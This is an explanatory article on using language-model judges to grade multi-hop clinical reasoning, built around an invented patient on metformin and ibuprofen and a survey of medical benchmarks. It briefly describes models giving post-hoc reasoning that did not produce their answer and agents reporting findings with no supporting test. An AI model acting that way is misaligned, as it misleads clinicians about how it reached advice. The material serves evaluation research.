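# Using a language model to grade multi-hop clinical reasoning: evidence use, intermediate steps and causal chains

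## What is graded, and what a final answer leaves out

LLM-based grading of clinical reasoning is a way to evaluate medical AI. One large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers a question about a patient, and another model marks the answer against criteria written by people. Researchers call this second model an LLM judge. It is usually an ordinary commercial model given a long prompt that contains the question, a reference answer, the answer under review and the marking rules. It returns a verdict, often with a short justification.

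Developers use language models as judges because free-text answers are hard to grade. Two correct answers may have few words in common, so a program that matches strings will mark one of them wrong. Physicians could grade both, but they cannot read thousands of answers each time a developer changes a model. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) traces the method to two 2023 projects, G-Eval and MT-Bench, whose judges gave a single overall assessment. Later tools, such as Prometheus and FLASK, scored named skills or criteria separately.

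Most medical tests of LLMs still use answer-only grading, which scores the final diagnosis, option or recommendation and ignores the reasoning before it. On a multiple-choice exam, a few lines of code can do this by comparing the chosen letter with the answer key. An LLM judge can do it too, if it is prompted to check only whether the recommendation agrees with the key. Jiang and colleagues grant that this approach is cheap and reproducible, but object that it measures the wrong thing. They cite Ahmed Alaa and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that a leading model's success on exam items only weakly predicts its success on real clinical cases.

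### A question with several hops

Some questions about a patient, such as "What was her kidney function in May?", can be answered from a single line of the record. A multi-hop clinical question requires the reader to combine two or more separate facts, which may come from notes written months apart by different people.

An invented patient with type 2 diabetes is already taking the drug metformin when the example begins. In June she asks why she feels sick and what she should change. Four facts in her record are relevant to the answer.

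| Node | What the record contains | Link to the next node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | March: she starts taking ibuprofen | Ibuprofen impairs her kidneys, and their filtration rate falls |
| 2 | May: her kidney filtration rate is 38, down from 62 | Her kidneys clear less metformin, so the old dose is now too high |
| 3 | Her metformin stays at 1,000 mg twice daily | Metformin builds up in her body and makes her feel sick |
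| 4 | From June: nausea | |

The conclusion is to stop the ibuprofen, reduce or pause the metformin, and recheck her kidney function.

Each fact or step in the sequence is a node. The causal or temporal relation between two nodes is a link. The reference chain is the full, expert-approved sequence of nodes and links that leads to the correct answer. This one has four nodes and three links.

Although the patient is fictional, the pharmacology in her case should be accurate, so each link needs checking. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID). emc's *Glucophage 500 mg film coated tablets*, the UK prescribing information for a brand of metformin, lists NSAIDs among the medicines that can acutely impair the kidneys, and advises caution when a patient on metformin starts one. That supports the link from ibuprofen to the fall in filtration.

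The next link depends on how the body gets rid of metformin. The drug leaves unchanged in the urine, so it stays in the blood for longer when the kidneys filter less. The filtration rate is an estimate, in millilitres per minute, of how much blood the kidneys clean. The maximum dose listed by emc depends on this rate: 3,000 mg a day at a rate of 60 to 89, but 1,000 mg a day at 30 to 44. The patient takes 2,000 mg a day, which was well within the limit when her rate was 62. Her rate is now 38, so the same dose is double the limit. Node 3 is easy to miss because it records something that did not happen, a change to her prescription.

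The link from metformin to nausea is the least certain of the three. Nausea is a very common side effect of metformin, but emc notes that it occurs mostly at the start of treatment and usually goes away without intervention. Nausea that begins months into a steady prescription needs another explanation, and accumulation of the drug is a good candidate. *Metformin Associated Lactic Acidosis in the Intensive Care Unit*, a case report, describes a 63-year-old man on metformin who had a week of nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain before he reached hospital with failing kidneys and a build-up of acid in the blood, a condition the report calls rare but potentially fatal. A single case is weak evidence, and this man also had a history of alcohol use disorder. Ibuprofen can also upset the stomach by itself.

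So the chain ends in a defensible inference, which is normal in medicine. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) judges each reasoning step by whether a clinician could defend the inference on the evidence available at that point. A step does not have to follow by strict logic, because clinical reasoning is often probabilistic.

The conclusion allows "reduce or pause" because official advice supports both, and a marking key that accepted only one would fail some good doctors. Diabetes on the Net, summarising UK guidance, gives a reduced dose of 1 g a day for patients whose rate is below 45. The US drug regulator, FDA (2016), tells doctors to weigh the benefits and risks of continuing below 45 and to stop the drug below 30. In Europe, EMA's *Metformin and metformin-containing medicines* (2016) allowed the drug for patients with rates of 30 to 59. A rate of 38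 therefore does not by itself rule metformin out. But emc advises a temporary stop while another condition is affecting the kidneys, and this patient's rate has just dropped by more than a third.

### How a guess earns the mark

Without the record, a model told only that a woman takes metformin and feels sick can still recommend pausing the metformin. It needs only the general fact that metformin often causes nausea, which is widely documented. The FDA lists nausea among the drug's common side effects, and *Metformin-Associated Lactic Acidosis* (Ashraf, Upreti and colleagues, 2022) describes stomach and bowel complaints from it as quite common. If the answer key reads "reduce or pause metformin", the guess gets full marks.

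The patient fares worse, because she keeps taking ibuprofen and nobody rechecks her kidneys. In a few weeks, when the nausea has settled, her doctor may well restart the metformin at the old dose. Ashraf and colleagues treated a woman whose usual filtration rate was 45. She arrived with acute kidney injury and severe lactic acidosis and needed emergency dialysis.

A stricter key that also required the other two parts of the conclusion, stopping the ibuprofen and rechecking the kidneys, would fail the incomplete answer above and make a lucky answer less likely. But a correct conclusion still would not show that the model had used the record. Standard prescribing advice already calls for close kidney monitoring whenever a patient combines an NSAID with metformin, so a model that saw only a list of this patient's medicines could make all three recommendations without using the fact that her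 filtration rate had already fallen from 62 to 38.

Answer-only grading can also give too little credit. Suppose a model sets out all four nodes and all three links correctly, then recommends a lower dose of metformin but doesn't mention stopping the ibuprofen. Under the strict key it scores zero, the same as a model that wrote nothing. A developer who sees only the two scores cannot tell that the first model went wrong only at the last step.

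A judge can grade the reasoning chain as well as the final answer. The fullest example is in *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, May 2026), which tests how well medical assistants remember a simulated patient's year of consultations. Each multi-hop question requires a chain across three to five remembered facts, and the judge scores the chain's nodes, links and completeness before it accepts an answer.

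*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) instead divides reasoning into six stages and assesses each separately: identifying relevant findings, calculating, matching the case to published evidence, applying that evidence, recommending next steps, and a check for critical errors. The last stage covers faults such as altering a reported value or treating a test that nobody ran as if it had a result. For the invented patient, these stages would distinguish a model that overlooked the value of 38 from one that saw it but did not know the dose limit.

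Her question also mixes two kinds of reasoning, diagnosis (why she feels sick) and treatment (what she should change). *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, published in 2026, warns that a judge may reliably assess whether the evidence supports a diagnosis but fail to assess whether a treatment comes at the right time. None of the 49 studies in the review tested judges separately on such kinds of reasoning. A single score for a medical judge therefore doesn't show which kinds of reasoning it assesses well.

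### Precision and recall

An answer can state things that are false or leave out things that matter, and graders need a separate number for each. Precision is the share of the answer's statements that are correct, and recall is the share of the facts in the reference that the answer contains.

Suppose a model tells the invented patient that she takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice daily, that she has felt sick since June, and that she should pause the drug because it often causes nausea. Both facts it states about her are true, so the answer's precision is 2 out of 2, or 100%. It contains two of the four nodes, so its recall is 50%. Another model gives all four nodes but adds that she had a kidney stone in April, which is not in her record. That answer's recall is 100% and its precision is 4 out of 5, or 80%.

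A grader who measured only precision would prefer the answer that missed both the ibuprofen and the kidneys. Well-known automatic fact-checkers for long answers, such as FActScore, have this problem because they split a text into small claims and verify each one, but cannot detect missing claims. Jiang and colleagues cite Nazanin Jafari and colleagues (2026), who measured both precision and recall outside medicine and found that current models do markedly better on precision. Grading only precision therefore tests models on the measure where they already do better.

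Precision and recall can also describe a judge, by comparing the answers it accepts with those physicians accept. If physicians accept 10 out of 20 answers, and the judge accepts 6 of those 10 and no others, its precision is 6 out of 6 and its recall is 6 out of 10. This judge is strict, since it accepts no bad answers but rejects four good ones. Whether that is a fault depends on what the marks are for.

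### Three meanings of faithfulness

Papers in this field call an answer or an explanation "faithful" in at least three senses, and much confusion comes from running them together.

In one sense, an answer is faithful if it agrees with the patient's record. If the record gives her filtration rate in May as 38, an answer that gives 48 is unfaithful. A judge can check this by comparing the answer with the record, provided that it has both. If its prompt contains only the reference chain, it can verify the four nodes but can't tell whether a remark about her blood pressure in April is true.

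Another is chain faithfulness, which is how closely the causal chain stated in the answer matches the reference chain. An answer can be true to the record and still fail here, as the advice to pause metformin "because it often causes nausea" does. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) describes a urology case in which the model correctly cited real findings, including mildly enlarged veins in the scrotum and a narrowed urinary opening, but wrongly recommended reassurance and no further imaging. The physician who reviewed the answer wanted further assessment and follow-up scans.

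A judge can also grade chain faithfulness by comparing the model's reasoning with the reference chain, but the grade is only as reliable as that chain. For example, a model that attributed the nausea to ibuprofen irritating the stomach would depart from the reference, yet a physician might hesitate to call it wrong.

Process faithfulness concerns whether the stated reasoning actually produced the answer. Jiang and colleagues take their definition from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who wrote in 2020 that an explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the output. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

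A model that writes out the reference chain without a flaw may have reached its advice by reasoning from the ibuprofen to the kidneys to the dose. Or the words "metformin" and "nausea" may have been enough to determine the advice, and the model wrote the rest to fit. Both processes can produce exactly the same text, so a judge that reads only the text has to give them the same mark, however much its prompt is improved. Jiang and colleagues write that checklists "verify what is stated, not why it was stated". An experimenter has to intervene to learn about the process, for instance by changing the filtration rate in the record and seeing whether the advice changes, and even then the result needs careful interpretation.

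Medical teachers have mostly been able to assume that a trainee's notes are a meaningful account of what the trainee thought, and the instruments they use to mark those notes rely on that assumption. Jiang and colleagues do not assume this of LLMs, so they score "expressed" clinical reasoning, meaning the reasoning shown in a response. This is narrower than reasoning itself but still worth scoring, because a doctor who reads that the filtration rate fell from 62 to 38 can check it against the record in a few seconds, whatever went on inside the model.

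## Writing the questions and the reference reasoning chains

A mistake in the reference chain becomes a mistake in every grade that depends on it. The chain for the invented patient on metformin and ibuprofen fits in a four-row table, but a benchmark needs hundreds of chains. The projects described below all had language models do much of the writing.

### Building one chain

The writer starts from the conclusion and includes only the facts in the record that a doctor would need to reach it, leaving out others such as the patient's flu vaccination. The writer can test each fact by deleting it and checking whether the conclusion is still just as well supported. If it is, the question has one hop fewer than the writer thought. The unchanged metformin dose belongs in the chain because, if the patient's doctor had already halved it in May, her nausea would need another explanation.

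Next, the writer puts the facts in date order, which can rule out rival explanations. This patient's kidney filtration rate fell in May, before her nausea began in June, so dehydration from vomiting does not explain the fall. Hospital records are often too vague about timing for this kind of argument. *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a benchmark based on the records of 100 hospital patients, assigns noon to events that have a date but no time, and places diagnoses near discharge. Because these times are partly made up, it avoids questions that depend on the exact order of events within a single stay.

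Each link then needs its own sentence naming the cause, the effect and the mechanism, because one event can follow another without being caused by it. Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) built *ClinTraceBench* to test how well models reason over patient histories with many visits. In 134 of their questions, a model has to say whether a laboratory value rose, fell or stayed similar after a treatment. They do not call the change an effect of the treatment, because they had not kept data on the patient's other drugs.

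The writer should work from the full record, because summaries tend to lose the links between facts. Wang, Zhao and Zhao inserted sentences in which a physician attributed a finding to a diagnosis, then had two memory programs and a summariser condense the records. The sample was small, but none of the four models that answered questions from the condensed versions recovered more than 1 of the 19 attributions. The condensed versions had usually kept the laboratory values.

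### Writing a question that needs the record

A model should not be able to answer the question from general knowledge alone, and developers can test this by asking the question without the patient's record. In *ClinTraceBench*, the four models answered 8% to 33% of the 6,271 questions correctly with no patient information, compared with 63% to 71% with the full record. The test without patient information cost between $0.13 and $5.27 per model, so cost is little reason to skip it.

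The 33% overstates how much guessing was possible. The correct answer to 1,500 of the questions is that the record holds insufficient information. GPT-4o-mini, which scored highest, gave that answer to 69% of them, and these made up about half of its correct answers. When the question asked for a specific laboratory value, every model scored 1% or less. On four-option questions about treatment, the best blind score was 26%, about the same as chance.

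The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. "Has ibuprofen damaged her kidneys?" reveals the first two nodes of the invented patient's chain, while "Why does she feel sick?" reveals only the last. Wang, Zhao and Zhao automatically reject any question whose text contains its answer. Reference chains need a wider check that covers every node.

The question set should include some questions that have no answer. A third of the 17,892 questions in *MedLoCoMo* are unanswerable, each made by changing an answerable question as little as possible. For the invented patient, who never took an antibiotic, one such question might be "Which antibiotic lowered her filtration rate?" A model that has learned to produce a fluent causal story for any medical question will invent a link here. With the full conversation history, GPT-5.1 declined to answer 90% of *MedLoCoMo*'s unanswerable questions,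 and the small model Gemma3-4B declined fewer than 1%.

### How MedMemoryBench produces its chains

*MedMemoryBench* has the fullest reference chains of the projects compared here. Wang and colleagues wrote profiles of 20 invented patients with chronic diseases, spread over ten disease groups such as diabetes and chronic kidney disease. For each patient, a graph of medical events shows how the illness develops, and a language model turns the events into conversations with a health assistant. This produced 2,020 sessions, about 100 per patient, with roughly eight turns in each.

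The team plants "trap" events in these histories, which are facts about one patient that make the usual advice wrong. In one of its examples, a patient mentions an allergy to sulfonamides, a group of drugs that includes some antibiotics, so a standard prescription many sessions later may be dangerous. Separate AI agents devise the traps, write the questions and criticise the drafts. For some questions, the reference also records the generic answer that a careless model would probably give. For the invented patient, that would be the advice that nausea from metformin usually settles by itself.

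The traps do lead systems to wrong answers. Wang and colleagues tested Letta, a program that manages an AI assistant's memory, on 87 safety-critical questions about five of the patients, and it answered 60 correctly. It did worst on questions where the answer had to respect a constraint specific to the patient, getting 7 out of 12 right.

The assistant under test receives the sessions in order and answers questions at checkpoints along the way. Each question may depend only on facts recorded by its checkpoint. If a question at checkpoint *c* depends on facts *f₁* to *fₙ*, then time(*fᵢ*) ≤ *c* for every one of them, where time(*fᵢ*) is when the fact entered the record. Without this rule, the reference could include a test result that did not yet exist, and the judge would penalise a model for omitting it. Suppose the invented patient admits in July that she has been taking ibuprofen since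 January. The chain for a question in June cannot include the ibuprofen, even though she started taking it before her nausea began.

Thirteen licensed physicians corrected the material at two stages. Before the conversations existed, they checked that each disease progressed plausibly, fixed doses and terminology, and added missing events such as necessary examinations or typical complications. Later they compared each reference answer with the conversations and revised questions that were ambiguous or too easy. They began with a pilot and reviewed one another's work. Wang and colleagues also describe the annotators as engineering staff in the medical division of Ant Afu, Ant Group's health assistant, so the review was internal.

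All this work produced 1,939 questions, of which only 191 are multi-hop. That is fewer than ten per patient.

### Real records and published cases

The great advantage of an invented patient is that the writer knows why everything happened. If the event graph gives ibuprofen as the cause of the kidney trouble, then it is the cause. In a real record, the cause is somebody's opinion and often isn't written down. But invented patients may be tidier than real ones, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations may not match the diversity of real consultations.

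*ClinTraceBench* and *MedLoCoMo* both start from MIMIC-IV, a large database of de-identified hospital records, and use a language model to rewrite the records as conversations between doctor and patient. The medical facts are real, but the dialogue is not. Wang, Zhao and Zhao give every event an identifier and put each question and answer through six layers of checks:

- L0: the data fields have the right format.
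- L1: the event behind the question really appears in the conversation, or really is missing if the question is unanswerable.
- L2: a program recomputes the answer from the original record.
- L3: the question does not contain the answer.
- L4: the questions are spread as planned over diseases and patients.
- L5: a person checks a sample.

At the last layer, the authors inspected 370 questions by hand and agreed with the automatic answer on 366. These checks give strong assurance about facts, since anyone with access to the database can trace an answer to its source. They give much less assurance about causes. The programs can confirm that a creatinine value of 1.7 is in the record, but the fields they read contain dates, values, codes and drug names, and don't record whether one thing led to another.

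The references in *MedLoCoMo* contain even less detail. Half of its questions span several hospital admissions, and each of these must cite at least two admissions as evidence. But the answer has at most ten words, and the reference doesn't include the steps that connect the admissions, so a judge would have no chain to compare with the model's reasoning. The references can still show where models struggle. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 88% of the answerable questions about a single admission, but only 40% of those that span several.

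Published case reports contain reasoning written by the clinicians who treated the patient. For *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) began with 98,994 open-access reports and kept those that discussed a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings. They had OpenAI's o4-mini split each report into a case presentation, a list of the author's reasons and a final diagnosis. After further filtering, including a check by a second model against the original article, 14,489 cases remained. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) derives its reference reasoning for 1,453 patients in a similar way.

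| Project | Origin of the facts | What the reference contains | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (*MedMemoryBench*) | Invented patients | Chain of 3 to 5 nodes with causal links | 13 physicians, at two stages |
| *ClinTraceBench* | Hospital database fields | Answer tied to identified events | Authors, 370 of 6,271 questions |
| *MedLoCoMo* | Hospital database fields and notes | Short answer and the supporting turns or admissions | About 300 of 17,892 questions |
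| Wu and colleagues | Published case reports | List of the author's reasons | 4 physicians, 100 of 14,489 cases |

Case reports are easy to collect and contain real reasoning, but doctors usually publish a case because it is rare or complicated. A benchmark made from them is therefore a poor test of how a model reasons about ordinary patients, such as one whose painkiller has affected her kidneys. Doctors also leave out reasons that seem obvious to them, so Wu and colleagues measure only recall and do not penalise a model for giving extra reasons. A model may also have been trained on the reports, since only about 16% of them date from 2024 or later.

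Physician time limits all of these projects. Wu and colleagues call expert verification of every step prohibitively expensive. The small samples in the last column of the table leave the error rates uncertain. The *MedLoCoMo* reviewers found no faults in about 300 questions. Even if they chose those questions at random, that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1%, or nearly 180 faulty questions in the whole set.

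### How much a node should contain

The size of a node affects the score. Suppose an answer about the invented patient covers everything in the chain except the ibuprofen, which caused the whole problem. The answer covers 3 of the 4 nodes in the original table, or 75%. If the writer merges the kidney result and the metformin dose into one node, the same answer covers 2 of 3, or 67%. If the writer instead splits the kidney result into the old and new values, and the prescription into dose and frequency, it covers 5 of 6, or 83%.

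Large nodes also leave the judge to decide what counts as a match. One case from Wu and colleagues concerns a liver transplant patient with psychosis. The report's author rules out tacrolimus, an anti-rejection drug, as the cause for two reasons: its blood level had not risen before the psychosis began, and the psychosis continued after the level fell. The reference lists this argument as a single item. A model that ruled out the drug because its level was low received full credit, although it had left out half the argument.

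Very small nodes have the opposite problem, because a node that contains only "kidney function" or "inflammation" would match almost any medical answer. Wang and colleagues guard against this by instructing their judge that if a node contains a specific value, such as a thyroid hormone reading of 0.02, the answer must give that value or an equivalent.

A reasonable compromise is to make each node one recorded event and note which details an answer must include. The remembered facts in *MedMemoryBench* are about this size, averaging 54 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly a sentence or two. For the kidney node, the writer could require the value of 38 and the fact that it had fallen, and make the month optional. The writer can also give more weight to nodes that are essential to the conclusion, like the ibuprofen.

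### More than one valid chain

Clinicians can reach the same conclusion by different routes. A doctor who thinks ibuprofen has irritated the invented patient's stomach would still stop the drug and recheck her kidneys, but would lose marks if the reference includes only metformin build-up. The problem is severe in *MedMemoryBench*, whose judge rejects even an equivalent mechanism if it differs from the reference.

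*ClinTraceBench* shows that scores are hard to interpret when only one answer is accepted. In 53 of its questions, the model receives a later diagnosis and must list the earlier findings that support it. Only an exact match with the reference list gets credit. With the full record, the four models succeeded on 19% to 28% of these questions. Some of the failures were surely bad reasoning, but a list also scores zero if it includes one extra finding that a cardiologist would accept, and the percentages include both kinds of failure.

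The writer can store several complete chains and have the judge use whichever best fits the answer. This is simple, but clinicians have to approve each chain, and a long list of alternatives makes it easier for a weak answer to match one by luck. If the chains differ at only one point, the writer can instead store a single chain and mark the two nodes or links at that point as interchangeable.

It is often better to change the question. "Why is her current dose of metformin no longer safe?" rules out stomach irritation from ibuprofen as an answer, because the irritation has no bearing on the dose limit. However, this question gives away more of the answer than "Why does she feel sick?"

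To find alternative reasoning chains, a second clinician can answer the question from the record before seeing the reference. If the two clinicians take different routes, the writer finds out before a model loses marks for taking the one missing from the reference.

### When a later entry replaces an earlier one

A chain can obey the rule that facts may not come after the question and still use a fact that is out of date. Suppose the invented patient stops taking ibuprofen and her filtration rate recovers to 65 in July. At that rate, her old dose of 2,000 mg a day is within the limit again. A question in August about whether that dose is safe needs the July value, and a chain that used the earlier value of 38 would lead to the wrong advice.

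But the old value should stay in the reference material, because another question in August might ask why she was ill in June, and that chain needs the 38. So each node should record when it started and stopped being true, and each question should make clear which date it concerns. Wang and colleagues have 195 questions that ask for a patient's latest status. They examined the failures of three memory systems and attributed about 20% to using an outdated fact when a newer one applied.

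Corrections need different treatment. If the laboratory reports that it mixed up two samples in May and her rate was never 38, the writer has to remove that value from every chain that treats it as a fact about her kidneys. The value may still belong in a chain that explains why her doctor changed a prescription in May, because the doctor acted on it.

### When a model drafts the reference

A reference reasoning chain drafted by a language model reflects that model's tendencies, which may include favoring textbook explanations or omitting steps that clinicians would include. Other models with similar training may share those tendencies and would then score well for resembling the model that drafted the reference. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their benchmark, since models generated the conversations and much of the underlying content.

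Separating the roles helps, but few projects do it completely. In *ClinTraceBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote conversations and phrased the questions, and was also one of the four models tested. It did not come first. Ordinary code computed the reference answers from the records, so the model had little chance to influence them. *MedLoCoMo* generated its material with a Qwen3 model and tested the later Qwen3.5 models, which come from the same developer. Wu and colleagues used o4-mini both to extract the authors' reasons and to judge whether other models had given them, which could favour answers phrased as o4-mini would phrase them.

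Review by physicians catches some of this bias. A physician reading a draft will notice a wrong dose more easily than a missing step, so it matters that the *MedMemoryBench* annotators were explicitly told to add missing events. A stronger test would be to have clinicians write a sample of chains from the record alone, then compare them with the model's drafts node by node.

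## Checking whether an answer uses the patient's own record

Once the reference chain exists, a judge can check an answer for evidence use, which means using specific facts from the patient's record rather than general medical knowledge. The two can sound alike. "Metformin builds up when the kidneys are weak" is true of anyone who takes the drug. But a model could hardly have written "Your filtration rate has dropped from 62 to 38, so 2,000 mg a day is now too much" without the invented patient's record.

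### Rules for patient-specific facts

Wang and colleagues put a similar pair of statements in the prompt for their multi-hop judge. They instruct it to treat a sentence that begins "Poor blood sugar control may lead to..." as general knowledge, which gets no credit, and a sentence reporting that the patient's fasting glucose rose from 6.8 to 8.2 as patient-specific.

The judge applies this standard to each node. Besides the rule about matching test values, the prompt requires an answer to reflect any date in the node, such as October 2024. An answer earns no credit for a node if it mentions only a related concept or gives a wrong value or date. For the invented patient, "your kidneys have got worse" is true but would earn no credit for the May result.

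For every node, the judge also writes a note stating what data the answer gave and whether they match. A physician who doubts a verdict can read these notes and find the node where the judge went wrong.

The prompt also requires clear signs that the information came from the patient's history, which is harder to establish. In the prompts for two simpler question types, described below, the judge receives the question, the reference answer with an explanation, and the model's answer, but not the passages the model was given. It therefore has to infer from the answer's wording alone whether the model took a fact from them or guessed it.

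### Latest status and personal advice

One of these types, the state-update question, asks for the patient's latest status, for example "What dose of metformin does she take now?" The answer is 1,000 mg twice daily, a dose common enough that a model might guess it. Wang and colleagues tell the judge to fail any "coincidentally correct" answer. An answer that seems generic or guessed fails even if it is close to the reference, and an answer that gives an outdated status also fails. The judge must state in its justification whether the model showed that it used the patient's history.

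This rule fits awkwardly with the instructions for the model under test, which ask for concise, direct answers and do not ask for evidence. A model that answers "1,000 mg twice daily" has followed those instructions, but a grader can't tell from the answer whether the model took the dose from the patient's record.

Inference questions ask for advice that depends on the patient's circumstances. The question writer can give the judge two items for grading these answers. One is a list of required patient facts, which for the invented patient might contain the ibuprofen, the filtration rate of 38 and the unchanged metformin dose. The other is the common wrong answer, the generic advice that some references record. The judge must fail an answer that ignores a required fact, matches the common wrong answer, or gives a correct recommendation without reasoning from the patient's own information.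 With the list, the judge no longer has to decide how personal an answer should be.

Systems do poorly under these rules. Letta, the memory program described earlier, had the best result on inference questions, with 53% correct. The best result on multi-hop questions was 32%, from a program called A-Mem.

An answer can also cite a specific fact that belongs to someone else. In a harder version of the test, Wang and colleagues added about 200 sessions per patient, in which the patient asks general health questions or asks on behalf of relatives ("my father recently has high blood pressure"). A-Mem's multi-hop score fell from 32% to 11%. Confusion between the patient and relatives may not explain the whole drop, because the added sessions also make searching harder. But a judge that rewards any precise value would give the father's blood pressure the same credit as the patient's, which is one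 reason to compare each value with a named node.

### Retrieved, mentioned, correct and relevant

When a patient's history is long, most AI medical assistants use a program that searches it and passes a few passages to the language model. A fact can get lost or go wrong at several points between the record and the conclusion. The table traces the May kidney result through these points.

| What has to be true | How it can fail for the invented patient | How to check |
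|---|---|---|
| The system retrieved the fact | The search returns her March visit but not the May result | Compare the retrieved passages with the reference facts |
| The answer mentions it | The model reads the result but writes only "pause your metformin" | Look for the result in the answer |
| The answer states it correctly | "Your filtration rate was 48 in May" | Compare the value and date with the record |
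| It supports the conclusion | "Your rate is 38. Metformin often causes nausea, so pause it" | Read the argument |

The last answer in the table contains the right value, so it would pass a check for exact numbers. But its advice is based on a general fact about the drug and doesn't depend on that value.

Wang and colleagues measure retrieval separately from the answer. For a question *q* that needs a set of facts *K*, and a system that retrieves text *R*:

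Recall(*q*) = (number of facts in *K* that *R* covers) / (number of facts in *K*)

A judge decides whether *R* covers the core meaning of each fact, even if the wording differs. If the question about the invented patient needs four facts and the search returns three, recall is 75%, regardless of what the model then writes.

Higher recall did not reliably lead to more correct answers. On multi-hop questions, a program called MemRL had the highest recall, 47%, but answered only 12% of them correctly. A-Mem had a recall of 25% and answered 32% correctly. The three programs with recall above 40% averaged about 15% correct answers, compared with 19% for the other nine.

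Retrieval still matters. Wang and colleagues examined the failures of three systems and attributed about 40% of them to needed facts that were missing from the retrieved passages. In another 12%, the system had the right evidence but reasoned badly from it. About 18% of the failed answers left out an important fact about the patient, and a reader cannot tell from the omission alone whether the search had found that fact.

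The recall figures may also understate what the model can see in Letta, which keeps some important facts permanently in the model's prompt and so has less need to search for them. The strict judge widens the gap too, because it rejects answers from models that read and used a fact without stating it.

### When the record gets longer

To separate finding the evidence from reasoning with it, a researcher can ask the same question twice, once with the evidence supplied and once with the whole record. Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ObGynLongBench*, did this with the records of 976 pregnancies at one hospital, written in Chinese. They wrote 1,500 multiple-choice questions, each set at a particular date in a pregnancy, and removed everything recorded later. Seventeen models answered every question under three conditions:

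- with only the evidence that supports the answer
- with all the records from the day of the decision
- with the full history up to that point, which averaged about 31,000 tokens

AI agents collected the evidence, although the prompt for the evidence-only condition describes it as curated by another physician. Three resident physicians later audited 100 questions and judged 96 of the reference answers correct, one incorrect and three uncertain. They did not rate the evidence lists, so the lists may omit facts that a physician would have included.

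All 17 models did worse with the full history than with the evidence alone, by 14.5 percentage points on average. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, fell from 79% to 69%. The question and the correct answer were the same in both conditions, so the loss comes from having to find the evidence in the full history. Better searching would not fix every error, because Gemini-3-Flash got about a fifth of the questions wrong even with the evidence alone.

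Fourteen of the models did better with the full history than with only the same-day records, so the older entries were useful as well as distracting. The three exceptions were all specialised medical models. With the full history, the models averaged 61% on questions that depend on one clear finding and 54% on questions that depend on evidence spread over time.

Xiang and colleagues then used a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to grade how well the models' written reasons used the evidence. The judge receives the question, a numbered list of the supporting evidence, and the model's chosen option and reasons. It lists the evidence items the model used and gives a score from 0 to 5. A 5 requires several relevant facts tied to the conclusion. An answer with only vague references to "labs" or "chart" gets no more than a 3, and one that ignores the evidence gets a 0. The judge may count implicit use,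 and the model does not have to restate every item.

In the six models graded for evidence use, both evidence-use scores and accuracy were lower on cases with longer histories. The authors infer that weaker use of evidence explains part of the drop in accuracy. That is plausible, but they compared different cases instead of lengthening the same ones, and a long history usually means a later stage of pregnancy, when the decisions may be harder. All 17 models were less accurate on a patient's later questions than on her first, by 5.4 points on average.

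The scores also depend somewhat on the judge. Xiang and colleagues had three other models regrade 100 of the answers and measured agreement with a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The three models agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.85, but with DeepSeek, the original judge, at only 0.73 to 0.77. Xiang and colleagues did not compare any of the judges with physicians.

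Models recovered part of the loss when they could search for the information they needed. Three Qwen models averaged 60% when they read the full history in one pass. They reached 64% when they could first identify the decision to be made and then run several searches.

### Asking for the source

A grader can also ask the model where it found each fact. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) follows every question about a patient's hospital discharge summaries with another that asks for the source. The model chooses among five sets of note numbers and section headings, and only the smallest set that fully supports the answer is correct. Wrong options include sets that support only part of the answer and sets that add an irrelevant section. Because the model picks from a fixed list, a program can grade its choice without a judge.

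Medical experts reviewed all 8,036 of these question pairs. Across 24 models, accuracy was 22 percentage points lower on sources than on content. GPT-5.4 answered 98% of the content questions correctly, but for about 11% of all questions it gave the right answer and then the wrong source. For Ministral-3-3B, a small model, that share was 45%.

Some of these errors are mild. A model that picks the correct sections plus an unnecessary one scores the same as a model that picks at random and misses. The reference sources were also harder to get right than the reference content, as experts revised 5.3% of the correct source options and 1.3% of the correct content options. A model that names the right section after answering may also have found it only when asked.

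*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids that last problem by logging each AI agent's search. The agents investigate 750 cases in a hospital database to determine, for example, whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan, and write a report with citations. The log shows what each agent looked up before it wrote. The paper reports four measures of grounding in the record for 16 systems.

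| What Chatrath and colleagues measure | Checked by | Range across systems |
|---|---|---|
| Cited record numbers that appear in what the agent retrieved | Code | 98.5–100% |
| Claims that the cited evidence supports | Judge | 87–97% |
| Required parts of the database that the agent searched | Code | 69–90% |
| Required findings that the report addresses | Judge | 60–84% |

Almost no system invents record numbers, so checking that the cited records exist barely distinguishes the systems. A real record can still fail to support the claim attached to it, so the judge also checks that the evidence concerns the right patient, hospital stay and time. Most of the unsupported claims were ones the judge could not verify from the cited evidence, and far fewer contradicted it. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the five systems with the highest share of supported claims all run OpenAI models. Chatrath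 and colleagues attribute such differences to the software that runs each agent, but a judge's bias toward text from related models could also contribute.

A search of the patient's record that returns nothing still counts as a search, because the absence of a result can matter. One patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen, and the record contained no test of that fluid. The correct verdict was that the data were lacking, but seven of the 16 systems reported that infection of the fluid had been ruled out. Every number in such a report can be correct, so a judge has to know which test result the claim requires and notice that it is missing.

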